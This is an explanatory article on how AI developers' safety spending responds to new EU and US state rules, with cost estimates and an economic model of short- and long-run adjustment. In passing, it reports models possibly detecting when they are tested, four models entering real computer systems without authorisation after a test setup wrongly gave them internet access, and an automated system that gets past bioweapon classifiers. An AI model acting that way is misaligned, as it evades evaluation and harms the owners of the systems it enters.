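# How AI developers' safety spending responds to new regulation in the short run and the long run

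## Safety spending, time horizons and the rules now in force

AI developers are the companies that train large AI models and sell access to them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their safety spending pays staff to test new models for dangerous abilities, run experiments on keeping models under control, and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes how this work in the United States rested largely on the companies' own promises until 2025. The European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and California's began in January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect in 2027, and six companies signed a safety accord with the White House in September 2026.

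Whether such rules make developers spend more on safety depends partly on how long the rules have been in force. In the first months, a developer has to work with its existing specialists, testing systems and contracts, but within a few years it can replace all of them. Spending might jump and then fall back as testing gets cheaper, start small and grow, or shift from one kind of safety work to another. There is little direct evidence, because the rules are new and developers seldom publish what they spend on safety. Much of the reasoning has to rely on formal models and on industries that governments have regulated for longer, and both need some care when applied to AI.

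### Safety spending and compliance spending

Safety spending is the money, staff time and computing power a developer uses to find, study or reduce the harm an AI system may cause. Compliance spending is what the developer spends to meet a legal duty and show that it has done so. Some spending is both, which makes figures for "the cost of regulation" hard to interpret.

A hypothetical developer is about to release a new model and wants to know whether it could help an amateur build a biological weapon. Its staff and a few hired biologists work for some weeks to get dangerous instructions out of the model. The developer would run this dangerous-capability test even if no law required it, because it fears a disaster or has promised the test to its customers. The test costs $2 million (the dollar figures here are invented). Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act, the Union's general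 law on artificial intelligence, has obliged providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The developer therefore runs the same test and spends another $300,000 to write it up in a form that a regulator can check.

The $2 million is now both safety spending and compliance spending, because the law requires a test the developer was already paying for. The $300,000 write-up is mostly compliance spending, though writing up a test sometimes reveals a gap in it. An accountant who adds up everything the law requires will report a compliance cost of $2.3 million, but the law caused only $300,000 of it.

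Other spending is either safety work or compliance, but not both. No current law requires research into why models deceive their users, so that research counts as voluntary safety spending. Under the bill text from the New York State Senate (2026), large developers must file a statement naming their main owners and pay a share of the supervising office's running costs. Filing the statement is purely compliance, since it doesn't make any model safer. The fee is a slightly less clear case because it helps pay the officials who will read accident reports, but it funds no safety work at the developer.

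### What counts as a response

A developer's spending response to a rule is the difference between what it spends with the rule and what it would have spent in the same period without it. Write S₁(t) for spending in year t under the rule and S₀(t) for spending in that year had the rule never existed. The response is then

R(t) = S₁(t) − S₀(t).

A developer's response to a rule is the difference between what it spends on safety with the rule and what it would have spent without it, and only one of these amounts can be observed. Comparing spending before and after the rule is badly misleading in a fast-growing industry, where safety spending may rise without any new rule. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on safety in the year before a law and $130 million in the year after. If it would have spent $125 million anyway, because it had larger models to test and more customers to lose, its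 response to the law is $5 million, rather than the $30 million increase between the two years.

A law can also change how a developer divides its safety spending without changing the total. Suppose the same developer spends $125 million with or without the law, but the law leads it to move $10 million from long-range research to pre-release tests and the documents that go with them. Whether that shift is a gain depends on what the abandoned research was worth, which is hard to know even afterwards.

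The American state laws may affect how developers divide their safety spending, because they cover only some kinds of harm. California's definition of "catastrophic risk", which New York and Illinois copy almost word for word, covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The harm must also come about in one of a few ways, such as weapons assistance, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model that escapes control. Studying how chatbots affect lonely teenagers is safety work in the ordinary sense, but it does not help a developer meet its duties on catastrophic risk. When budgets are tight, a manager therefore has a reason to favour work on the harms that the law lists.

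We write the response as R(t), a function of time, because a rule can raise safety spending in its first year and lower it in its fifth, or the reverse. A single figure for "the effect of the law" would not show this change.

### The short run, the long run and the wait before a rule starts

Economists define the short run as the period in which a firm cannot change some of its inputs. For an AI developer, these are mainly the specialists who can design dangerous-capability tests and interpret the results, the software that runs the tests, and existing contracts with suppliers and outside evaluators. The developer therefore has only a few, expensive ways to meet a new duty in the short run. It can move researchers from other projects, hire consultants, divert computing power to the tests, or release the model later. In the long run it can train new people, automate the tests, negotiate different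 contracts and change how it builds models. Developers and the companies that sell them audits and tests can also enter or leave the market.

No single date divides the short run from the long run, because a developer can move computing power from one job to another in an afternoon, while a contract runs until it expires and an experienced evaluator takes years to train. A developer also cannot increase the supply of some inputs by itself, such as qualified auditors. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of working with people who have technical expertise in the safety of the most advanced models, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. It is unclear how many firms will meet these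 conditions in January 2028, but if there are few, the early audits will probably be expensive.

Between a rule's announcement and its start, a developer has no duty yet but knows that one is coming. The length of this period varies a lot. California's governor signed SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect just over three months later. Illinois's governor signed that state's act on 6 July 2026, almost eighteen months before the first audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that this gap gives developers time to build a compliance program and coordinate it with any they already have for California and New York.

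With enough notice, a developer can complete part of its long-run adjustment before a rule takes effect. It can hire early and at a normal pace. Its spending then rises before the law requires anything, so a study that compares the year before the rule takes effect with the year after will miss some of the response. A company that grows large enough to be covered later gets much less warning. In Illinois, the audit requirement applies to a newly large developer 90 days after it first qualifies, so a company whose revenue passes the limit during 2028 would need an auditor by about April 2029.

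Preparing early is also risky because the text of a law may change. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, the state's counterpart to SB 53, on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment defined large developers by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company near the boundary that began preparing in January could have found in March that the heavier duties no longer applied to it, or that they now did apply.

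The EU's rules take effect in stages. The European Commission lists 2 August 2025 for the duties on new models, 2 August 2026 for its own powers to enforce them, and 2 August 2027 for models that were on the market before the duties began. A developer could reasonably treat any of these dates as the law's effective start.

### Rules that bind and rules that do not

A rule is binding on a developer if it requires more than the developer would have done anyway. The simplest case is a safety floor, a rule that sets a minimum level of safety or of safety effort. Let s be what the developer would spend voluntarily, m the spending needed to reach the minimum, and d the cost of documenting it all. Under the rule the developer spends whichever of s and m is larger, plus d, so its response is

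R = max(0, m − s) + d.

Suppose a developer voluntarily spends $100 million a year on safety, and a new rule adds $3 million in documentation costs. If the rule sets a floor that costs $80 million to reach, the developer's spending rises only by the $3 million. If the floor costs $120 million to reach, spending rises by $23 million. A less careful competitor with voluntary spending of $30 million and the same documentation costs would spend $53 million more under the $80 million floor. A rule can therefore add little to spending at the most careful company in an industry and much more at the least careful, in which case a survey of only the best-known developers would find almost no effect.

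The formula wrongly treats voluntary spending as constant. A developer may take the $3 million for documents out of its research budget, so that total spending stays the same but less of it goes to research. Voluntary spending may also fall. If competition would have pushed the careful developer down from $100 million to $60 million within three years, the $80 million floor binds in the third year and keeps $20 million in the budget. An outside observer would see spending fall from $100 million to $80 million and might well conclude that the law had failed.

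For the largest developers, California's law looks close to the non-binding case, at least at the start. Its central duty is to publish a safety framework, a document on how the company tests for and handles severe risks from its models. In the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature found that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently and sufficiently. Brookings reads much of the law as codifying what major companies already claimed to do. It reports that Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, said the requirements largely matched its existing practices, though this is the company's own account and "largely" allows for some differences. A developer can also meet the duty to publish a report on a new model by putting the required facts into a system card, the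 document that companies already tended to publish alongside a new model.

The duties that bind such a company are probably the smaller ones around the framework, such as sending a state office regular summaries of the risks from models used inside the company. Unusually for a minimum standard, the framework duty also lets the developer decide how strict it is. SB 53 requires a large developer to write a framework and comply with it, but the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The promises in the framework are enforceable, but the law doesn't prevent a cautious company from promising less than it actually does.

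### What each rule demands

A rule can require disclosure (publishing or reporting something), a process (such as testing every model before release), an outside check by someone independent of the developer, or a level of safety that a model must meet before it can be sold. The table sorts the main rules by these four types. "Operations" are the arithmetic steps used in training a model, and their number is the usual measure of training compute.

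| Rule | Whom it covers | Dates | Disclosure | Process | Outside check | Level of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All providers of such models; extra duties for "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Duties: 2 Aug 2025. Enforcement: 2 Aug 2026. Older models: 2 Aug 2027 | Yes, much of it to the regulator | Yes: test, assess, mitigate | No general duty | Risks need mitigation, with no stated level |
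| California, SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Signature: 29 Sep 2025. Start: 1 Jan 2026 | Yes | Yes, of the developer's own design | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | Signature: 19 Dec 2025. Amendment: 27 Mar 2026. Start: 1 Jan 2027 | Yes | Yes, of the developer's own design | No | No |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Same thresholds as California | Signature: 6 July 2026. First duties: 1 Jan 2027. Framework and audit: 1 Jan 2028 | Yes | Yes, of the developer's own design | Yes, a yearly audit of compliance | No |
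| White House Accord (voluntary) | Six signatory companies | Signature: 29 Sep 2026. Team and auditor: 31 Dec 2026. Internal standards: 31 Jan 2027 | Very little | Yes | Yes, by an auditor of the company's choice | No, each company sets its own standards |

The European rules regulate developers' work most extensively. Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models with systemic risk, which roughly means risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents. They must evaluate their models using protocols "reflecting the state of the art", so the required effort can rise in the long run as testing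 methods improve, without an amendment to the law.

How much effort the Act requires today is less clear. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Act mostly leaves testing to providers. Providers can sign a detailed guide called the Code of Practice, and the Commission lets them rely on it to demonstrate compliance. But the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A developer would therefore have to guess the value of m in the formula above.

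*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes California as trusting companies to design their own risk management while requiring them to disclose the evidence behind it. A developer's framework must cover ten topics, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it secures unreleased weights and how it uses third parties to assess risk. A company could apparently meet the last requirement by explaining that it rarely uses them. The duties also fall due at different times, which affects how their cost changes over time. The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) lists them: a report with each new or substantially modified model, a yearly review of the framework, and a notice within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger). A developer that releases models more often pays for more reports,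 but the framework review remains yearly.

New York's amended act closely follows California's, with a few differences. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California's text uses only "approaches". Incident reports are due within 72 hours. Large developers must renew their ownership statement at least every two years. The supervising office may also consider further reporting requirements by regulation, so the burden could grow without a new vote in the legislature.

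Illinois adds an audit requirement and phases in its duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the company disclosure statement and the whistleblower protections in January 2027, and the framework and the audit a year later. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, describes any material deviations and assesses internal controls. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Since the act mainly requires the developer to follow its own framework, a company with modest promises and tidy records could pass easily, and the audit does not assess whether its model is safe enough.

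The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed it. The companies promised four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes their commitment to these measures "regardless of whether this is required of companies". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The deadlines came later, at a meeting on 3 December 2026, according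 to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Any safety spending the six companies make to keep these promises counts as voluntary if no law requires it, even if political pressure is strong.

None of these five rules sets a required level of safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed something like such a requirement, with mandatory testing and a power to block the release of models that fail high safety standards. Several bills in Congress would require evaluations before release or allow the government to halt dangerous systems, but Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, noted in November 2026 that none had become law.

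The three state laws are so similar that the effect of each is hard to estimate. Davis Wright Tremaine regards them as a de facto national standard. By the time New York's act starts, a large developer will have followed California's for a year, so S₀ for New York already includes spending on the California framework, and the additional response may be little more than faster incident reports and a fee. Illinois mainly adds the audit, but the six signatories of the accord have promised to hire an external auditor a year before Illinois requires one. If they would have kept that promise without the Illinois law, some of their 2028 spending on auditors is not a response to it; otherwise, all of it is.

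## How much developers spend on safety and what compliance adds

To work out how much a rule adds, an outsider needs to know what developers already spend on safety. The best financial evidence comes from Anthropic, which filed publicly on 26 October 2026 to sell shares on the stock market. It reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 in its prospectus, according to The Indian Express. Computing power and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic's operating loss was $693 million, so its operating costs for those six months were about $17 billion.

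Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* sorts the company's main costs into serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing, with no separate line for safety. Spending on safety researchers and their experiments presumably falls mostly under research and development, along with the training of new models. Anthropic did not disclose what it had spent on safety research in an earlier draft of the prospectus, which Reuters reviewed in September, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The company wrote that this research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. The newspaper's account of the October version also includes no total for safety or compliance.

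### The share of computing power that goes to safety

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives a partial figure for its safety spending. In a sample week, 13–20 July (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging*), about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). For research that AI systems carried out themselves, the share was about 12%. The safety work included alignment (getting models to act as people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations (Infobae, *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo*, 2026).

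Anthropic did the counting itself and calls the figures conservative because it classed work that served safety and capability equally as capability work. But a single week may not be typical. For example, a developer might test more than usual just before a release.

Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of the year. Six per cent of that is about $360 million, or roughly 2% of revenue. This calculation assumes that the 6% share, measured over one week in July, also held for the previous six months, and the $5.93 billion may include computing that Anthropic would not class as AI research. It also leaves out salaries and the classifiers that screen for dangerous customer requests.

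The share of computing power that goes to safety probably understates the share of people working on it. Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs less computing than training very large models, so a safety team can make up a large part of the research staff while using little of the computing power. The newsletter thezvi takes a total headcount of about 5,300 from the prospectus, but that includes everyone from researchers to sales staff. Anthropic reported computing partly because it is one of the easiest inputs for outsiders to verify (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

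Anthropic's 6% is a poor guide to the figures at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic presents itself as a company that puts safety first, so it may well not be typical. A comparison would require the others to count in the same way, and Anthropic published its methods so that they could. The day before Anthropic's post, OpenAI announced regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. Those reports may show what goes wrong at OpenAI, but they do not give the staff or computing power it devotes to preventing it.

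### Costs outside the safety budget

Some expensive safety decisions hardly appear as safety spending. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. Safety spending includes the engineers' work on that protection, but not any sales Anthropic loses because the model comes out later. The lost sales could easily exceed the cost of the work, since Anthropic says new models drive its revenue.

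Enforcing its terms of use may also cost Anthropic money. The company estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts revenue for those months at $33 billion, so these customers paid roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Turning them away sooner would probably cost much less, because Anthropic has more demand than computing power and could sell the capacity to someone else. Some of the violations also have little to do with safety. According to Mint, the customers probably include rival labs that train their own models on the answers of Claude, Anthropic's model.

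Developers incur other costs only if something goes wrong. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's warning that it may need to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". Retraining a model to remove a dangerous ability is safety work, but if the same training also makes the model better at coding, an accountant has no obvious way to split the cost between safety and other work.

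Older laws can also lead to compliance spending. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, formally demanded information from Anthropic on consumer protection, data privacy and the safety of its products. Answering it is compliance work, but the expense does not result from California's SB 53 or the EU AI Act.

### A forecast of what the EU's rules would cost

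The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the EU's rules while lawmakers were still negotiating them. It used Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, the strictest text then under discussion, and put the cost at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model, for models that take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations to train. The Future Society, a policy organisation, used this result to argue for stricter binding rules, so it was not neutral, but it published its assumptions, so others can check them.

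The total investment is the cost of chips, other hardware, energy and a year's salaries. The Future Society assumed that hardware and energy costs grow in proportion to training compute, while salaries stay at €41.4 million regardless of model size. It counted only the cost of the extra work that Article 28b would cause, leaving out the testing that developers already did. Its figure therefore estimates the response R rather than the cost of everything the law requires.

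The extra work has three parts:

- **Internal tests.** Five more people work for three months on a model of 10²⁴ operations. Three are operations or legal staff on €200,000 a year, and two are researchers on about €425,000, the highest salary The Future Society found in a job advertisement. Each tenfold increase in training compute makes the work last a third longer.
- **Outside evaluation.** Independent experts charge $3,000 a day for ten days a month, and the developer pays a flat fee of €30,000 and the staff who help them. The smallest model has a 10% chance of failing and needing a second evaluation. The largest has a 90% chance, and each of its evaluations takes three months instead of one.
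- **Documents and quality management.** These cost a flat €360,000. The figure comes from the European Commission's own impact assessment of 2021, which put a quality management system at about €330,000 and technical documentation at €20,000 to €30,000 for a high-risk AI system.

| Training compute (operations) | Investment in the model | Internal tests | Outside evaluation | Documents and quality management | Total bill | Share of investment |
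|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €60.7 million | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234.5 million | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,992.5 million | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1,414,000 | 0.07% |

Dividing the compliance bill by the investment gives a share of 1.36% in the top row, or 1.34% if the investment includes the bill itself. The share falls so steeply because the investment grows 33-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the bill grows only 1.7-fold.

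The percentages are low partly because The Future Society charged the full price of the chips to a single model, although developers can reuse them for later models. If each model bore a quarter of the hardware cost, the share would rise to about 1.8% at 10²⁴ operations and 0.26% at 10²⁶, so compliance would still be cheap for the largest models.

More importantly, the €1.4 million in the table covers testing and paperwork, but not the work of fixing a model that fails or the sales a developer loses while it waits for a second evaluation. If nine in ten of the largest models really failed their first evaluation, these omitted costs could be far larger than €1.4 million. The figure also covers only one model and doesn't show how the cost changes after the first year.

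The final law also differs from the draft. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations falls below the threshold at which the law presumes systemic risk, so its developer probably has less to do than The Future Society expected. But the estimate leaves out the cost of the copyright policy and the summary of training material. The Future Society called its figures back-of-the-envelope calculations. They are a reasonable guide to the rough cost of testing and paperwork, but they don't measure what any developer has paid.

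### The same bill for a small and a large developer

Suppose a rule costs every developer $2 million a year, whatever its size. Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, according to The Business Times' *Surging revenue, widening losses and a sweeping AI vision*, so the rule would have cost it 0.016% of its yearly budget. A hypothetical developer that spends $40 million a year would pay 5% of its budget.

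Suppose a large developer and a small one each put 5% of their spending into safety, which is $632 million at the large one and $2 million at the small one. If managers pay the compliance bill out of the safety budget, the large developer gives up 0.3% of its safety work and the small one gives up all of it. If half the bill pays for real tests and half for documents, the small developer's safety work falls only from $2 million to $1 million.

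The 0.016% figure may understate the large developer's burden, at least in the short run. At the salaries The Future Society used, $2 million pays for four or five senior researchers for a year. If the company employs only twenty people who can design the required tests, compliance would take up about a quarter of their time.

The small developer would have to pay to meet the EU's basic duties but probably not most of California's. For a company just above California's $500 million revenue threshold, compliance costs 0.4% of revenue.

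### Why spending is a poor measure of safety

A developer can become safer while spending less on safety. In October 2026 Anthropic reported on an automated system that tries to get past the classifiers the company uses to block help with biological weapons. The system matched or beat the best human submission from Anthropic's bug bounties, which reward people for finding such weaknesses, in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three classifier generations. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. If the automated system is also cheaper, the testing budget will shrink as the tests improve, and an observer who sees only the budget will conclude that the company cares less about safety.

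Spending can also rise without making anyone safer. Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that a model may detect when it is being tested, which it called a "significant limitation" on its ability to judge the model's safety. A developer could double its testing budget and learn little more about how such a model behaves in real use. Anthropic also wrote that the returns on its safety investments are currently unclear.

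Accidents make the figures even harder to interpret. In 2026 an outside company's testing environment mistakenly gave Anthropic's models internet access, and four of them got into real computer systems without authorisation. Anthropic investigated, which adds to safety spending, but it also suspended certain cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises, which probably reduces it. Total safety spending could therefore rise or fall, and neither change would show whether the next test is less likely to go wrong.

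Reported safety spending also depends on what counts as safety work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. They consider the boundary of such work too fuzzy for a perfect classification, and they expect companies to adjust or relabel their work to escape the limit, so their definition errs on the side of calling work "capabilities". Companies would have a similar incentive to relabel work as safety if a law or an investor rewarded high safety spending. Suppose a developer uses 6% of its research computing for pure safety work and another 10% for work that serves both safety and capabilities. If it counted only the pure safety work one year, it could report 16% instead of 6% the next year by changing its definition, even if its researchers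 did the same work.

### What a before-and-after study would need

Measuring a rule's effect requires figures from before the rule, and Anthropic's sample week in July 2026 is too late to provide them for the EU's duties or California's law. It could be a baseline for the Commission's enforcement powers or for the New York and Illinois laws, though the 6% may already include some preparation for them. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, and several measurements before the two state laws take effect would be much more useful than one.

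Researchers would need to know how much developers spend on safety as well as what share of spending it makes up. Anthropic's computing costs grew 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If the safety share of that computing had stayed the same, spending on safety computing would have grown by the same factor, with or without a new law. If the share had halved, the amount would still have almost doubled. The company could then advertise the increase in dollars while its critics complained about the falling share, and both would be accurate.

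A comparison group helps to separate the rule from the growth of the industry. Let A₀ and A₁ be the safety share of a developer that the rule covers, before and after it starts, and B₀ and B₁ the shares of a similar developer outside the rule. The estimated effect is

(A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀).

If the covered developer's share spent on safety rises from 5% to 7% and the other's from 4% to 5%, the estimated effect is one percentage point. The estimate is right only if the two shares would have changed by the same amount without the rule, which is a strong assumption here. The state laws cover the largest developers, and a smaller company may copy their methods or be subject to the EU's rules anyway.

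Someone also has to check the figures. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the disclosures. They want to slow AI development, but researchers could use the same records to study regulation. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a database in which a company logs each job's computing time and details such as its type, the model and the data. They think extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. An error of that size may be small enough to enforce a limit on capability research, which uses most of the computing in their example. But if the error is six percentage points of all computing, it is as large as the safety share that Anthropic reported. Anthropic's plan to let outside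 evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures could help, if the evaluators can see how staff classify each job.

Computing logs don't capture most of the paperwork, so a study would also need records of staff time. One per cent of Anthropic's workforce, about 53 people, would cost about €23 million a year even at €425,000 each. An outsider wouldn't notice if that group doubled, because the company spends $17 billion in six months. The records would need to show which hours went on legal duties and which of those hours the developer would have worked anyway. Managers would ideally decide what they would have done anyway before the rule starts, because afterwards a company that opposes the rule has reason to attribute too much work to it, and one that wants credit for good intentions has reason to call the same work voluntary.

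To connect spending with safety, the study would also need to measure results. A count of incidents could mislead, because better monitoring finds more of them and a busier company has more chances to cause them. A rate addresses the second problem but not the first. For example, Anthropic reported that its monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions its internal AI agents made in August 2026. If that rate doubled after a new law, the agents might be behaving worse, or Anthropic might have made the monitors stricter to comply.

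## Why the type of rule decides whether spending grows or falls back

Researchers doing a before-and-after study also have to choose how long after a rule takes effect to measure spending. Some rules have most of their effect in the first year, while others take several years to show one. The timing depends largely on whether the rule is a safety floor, which sets a minimum, or a safety incentive, which sets no minimum but makes each unit of safety worth more to the developer. Laws that make developers pay for the harm their models cause and subsidies for safety research are both incentives.

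Safety spending tends to start small and grow under an incentive, but to jump and then fall part of the way back under a floor. This happens because a developer can change some inputs right away and others only later.

### The Le Chatelier principle

In 1947 the economist Paul Samuelson borrowed an idea from the chemist Henry Le Chatelier, who had studied how a chemical system in balance reacts to a disturbance. In Samuelson's version, when the price of an input changes, a firm adjusts its purchases of that input at least as much in the long run, when it can adjust everything else, as in the short run. His result applied to small price changes that start from a long-run equilibrium. *The LeChatelier Principle* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1996) extended it to large changes.

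If the pay of people who test AI models goes up, a developer can at first do little except test slightly less, because it cannot yet change its testing software. Within a year or two, it can buy software that does part of the testers' work, and it then employs even fewer testers.

A safety incentive works through the same kind of chain. If a new liability law makes safety more valuable, the developer hires a few testers straight away. Having more testers makes better testing systems worth buying, and better systems make it worth hiring another tester. The full response therefore takes until the new systems are in place. Because only a few companies train the most advanced models, they may be able to set their own prices, but the result still holds. *Planning Horizons and the Monopolist* shows that a monopolist's demand for inputs also responds more to prices when it has longer to plan.

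A floor sets the amount of safety a developer must reach and lets the developer choose the cheapest way to reach it. In the long run, the developer has all the options it had in the short run, plus others. So if input prices stay the same, reaching the floor can never cost more in the long run than in the short run, and it usually costs less.

### An illustration with two inputs

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A developer produces safety S each year from staff, L, and testing systems, K:

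S = (L × K)^(1/3).

Each unit of staff (L) or systems (K) costs 1 a year. Doubling both raises safety (S) by only about 59%, because the easiest safety gains come first. A unit of safety is worth v to the developer, which chooses L and K to maximize vS − L − K. At first v is 3, and the best choice is one unit of each input, which gives safety of 1 and spending of 2.

A safety incentive now raises v from 3 to 3.3. In the short run K stays at 1, and the developer hires until the last unit of staff adds exactly what it costs:

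1.1 × L^(−2/3) = 1, so L = 1.1^(3/2) ≈ 1.15.

In the short run, spending rises to about 2.15. In the long run, the developer can also change K. It then does best with L = K = 1.1³ ≈ 1.33, which brings spending to about 2.66 and safety to 1.21.

Suppose the government had instead set a safety floor of S = 1.21. With K still at 1, the developer needs L = 1.21³ ≈ 1.77, so spending jumps to about 2.77. Once the developer can buy more systems, it meets the same floor with 1.33 units of each input, and spending falls to 2.66. The table also shows two intermediate steps, where the developer has bought some of the extra systems and chosen the best number of staff to go with them.

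| Testing systems (K) | Incentive: staff | Incentive: safety | Incentive: spending | Floor: staff | Floor: safety | Floor: spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 2.15 | 1.77 | 1.21 | 2.77 |
| 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.10 | 2.31 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 2.71 |
| 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.15 | 2.46 | 1.48 | 1.21 | 2.68 |
| 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.21 | 2.66 | 1.33 | 1.21 | 2.66 |

Both rules end with the same safety and the same spending. But in the first year the response is 0.77 to the floor and 0.15 to the incentive, so a researcher who measured only that year might conclude that floors are five times as powerful. Under the floor, spending is lower in the fifth year than in the first, although safety stays at 1.21 throughout.

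The floor delivers the extra safety sooner, which matters if the danger is urgent, but it puts more strain on staffing. Under the floor, the developer first expands its staff by 77% and later lays off a quarter of them, while under the incentive it hires steadily without layoffs.

### Adjustment costs

The illustration doesn't show how long the move from the top row to the bottom row takes, which depends on adjustment costs. These are the costs a firm pays to change an input, on top of the input's price. Examples include the costs of recruiting and training an evaluator and of moving years of test results into new software.

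Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2022), in *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle*, prove that the le Chatelier principle needs very few assumptions about adjustment costs. If inputs complement each other and a stronger incentive favours more of them, the short-run choice lies somewhere between the old choice and the long-run one, as long as a smaller change never costs more than a larger one in the same direction. Samuelson's principle, as extended by Milgrom and Roberts, is a special case in which some inputs cannot change in the short run and the others change for free.

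How quickly a developer responds depends on how the cost of a change rises with its size. If doubling the size of a change makes it four times as expensive, two half-steps cost half as much as one full step, so the developer spreads the change over several years. If every change costs the same regardless of size, the developer waits and then makes the whole change at once. Dekel and colleagues also compare decision-makers who plan ahead with a series of decision-makers who each serve for one period and consider only that period. The second group adjusts in the same direction but may adjust more slowly. A company could resemble this group if its managers answer for this year's budget and expect to change jobs before the next.

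In the illustration, the developer has a much stronger reason to adopt new testing systems under the floor than under the incentive. Under the floor, they cut its spending from 2.77 to 2.66, saving 0.11 a year. Under the incentive, they raise the value of safety minus its cost by only 0.024 a year. If adopting them costs 0.2, the developer recovers that in less than two years under the floor but needs more than eight under the incentive. A developer that expects its systems to be out of date within three years would adopt them only under the floor, and its spending under the incentive would stay at 2.15. The growth that theory predicts under an incentive may therefore take much longer than the fall under a floor, or not happen at all.

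Computing power adds another delay, because developers reserve much of it long in advance. In *The Le Chatelier Principle in dynamic models of the firm*, Rossana (2008) models a firm that must wait for delivery of the capital it orders, and finds that the principle holds between the short run and the delivery period. A developer waiting for a data centre can still give its safety team more computing power immediately, but only by taking it from training or from paying customers, so part of the short-run cost is lost revenue.

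### Specialist staff and evaluators

In the illustration, the developer can hire staff at once, and only the testing systems take time. At real developers, hiring skilled people may take longer. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, was struggling to hire despite having plenty of money. It had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. It has since secured commitments of around $71 million, enough to pay some 140 people that top salary for a year. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was short of talent, not money. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes Barnes as saying that METR is struggling to run all the assessments that companies and governments ask for.

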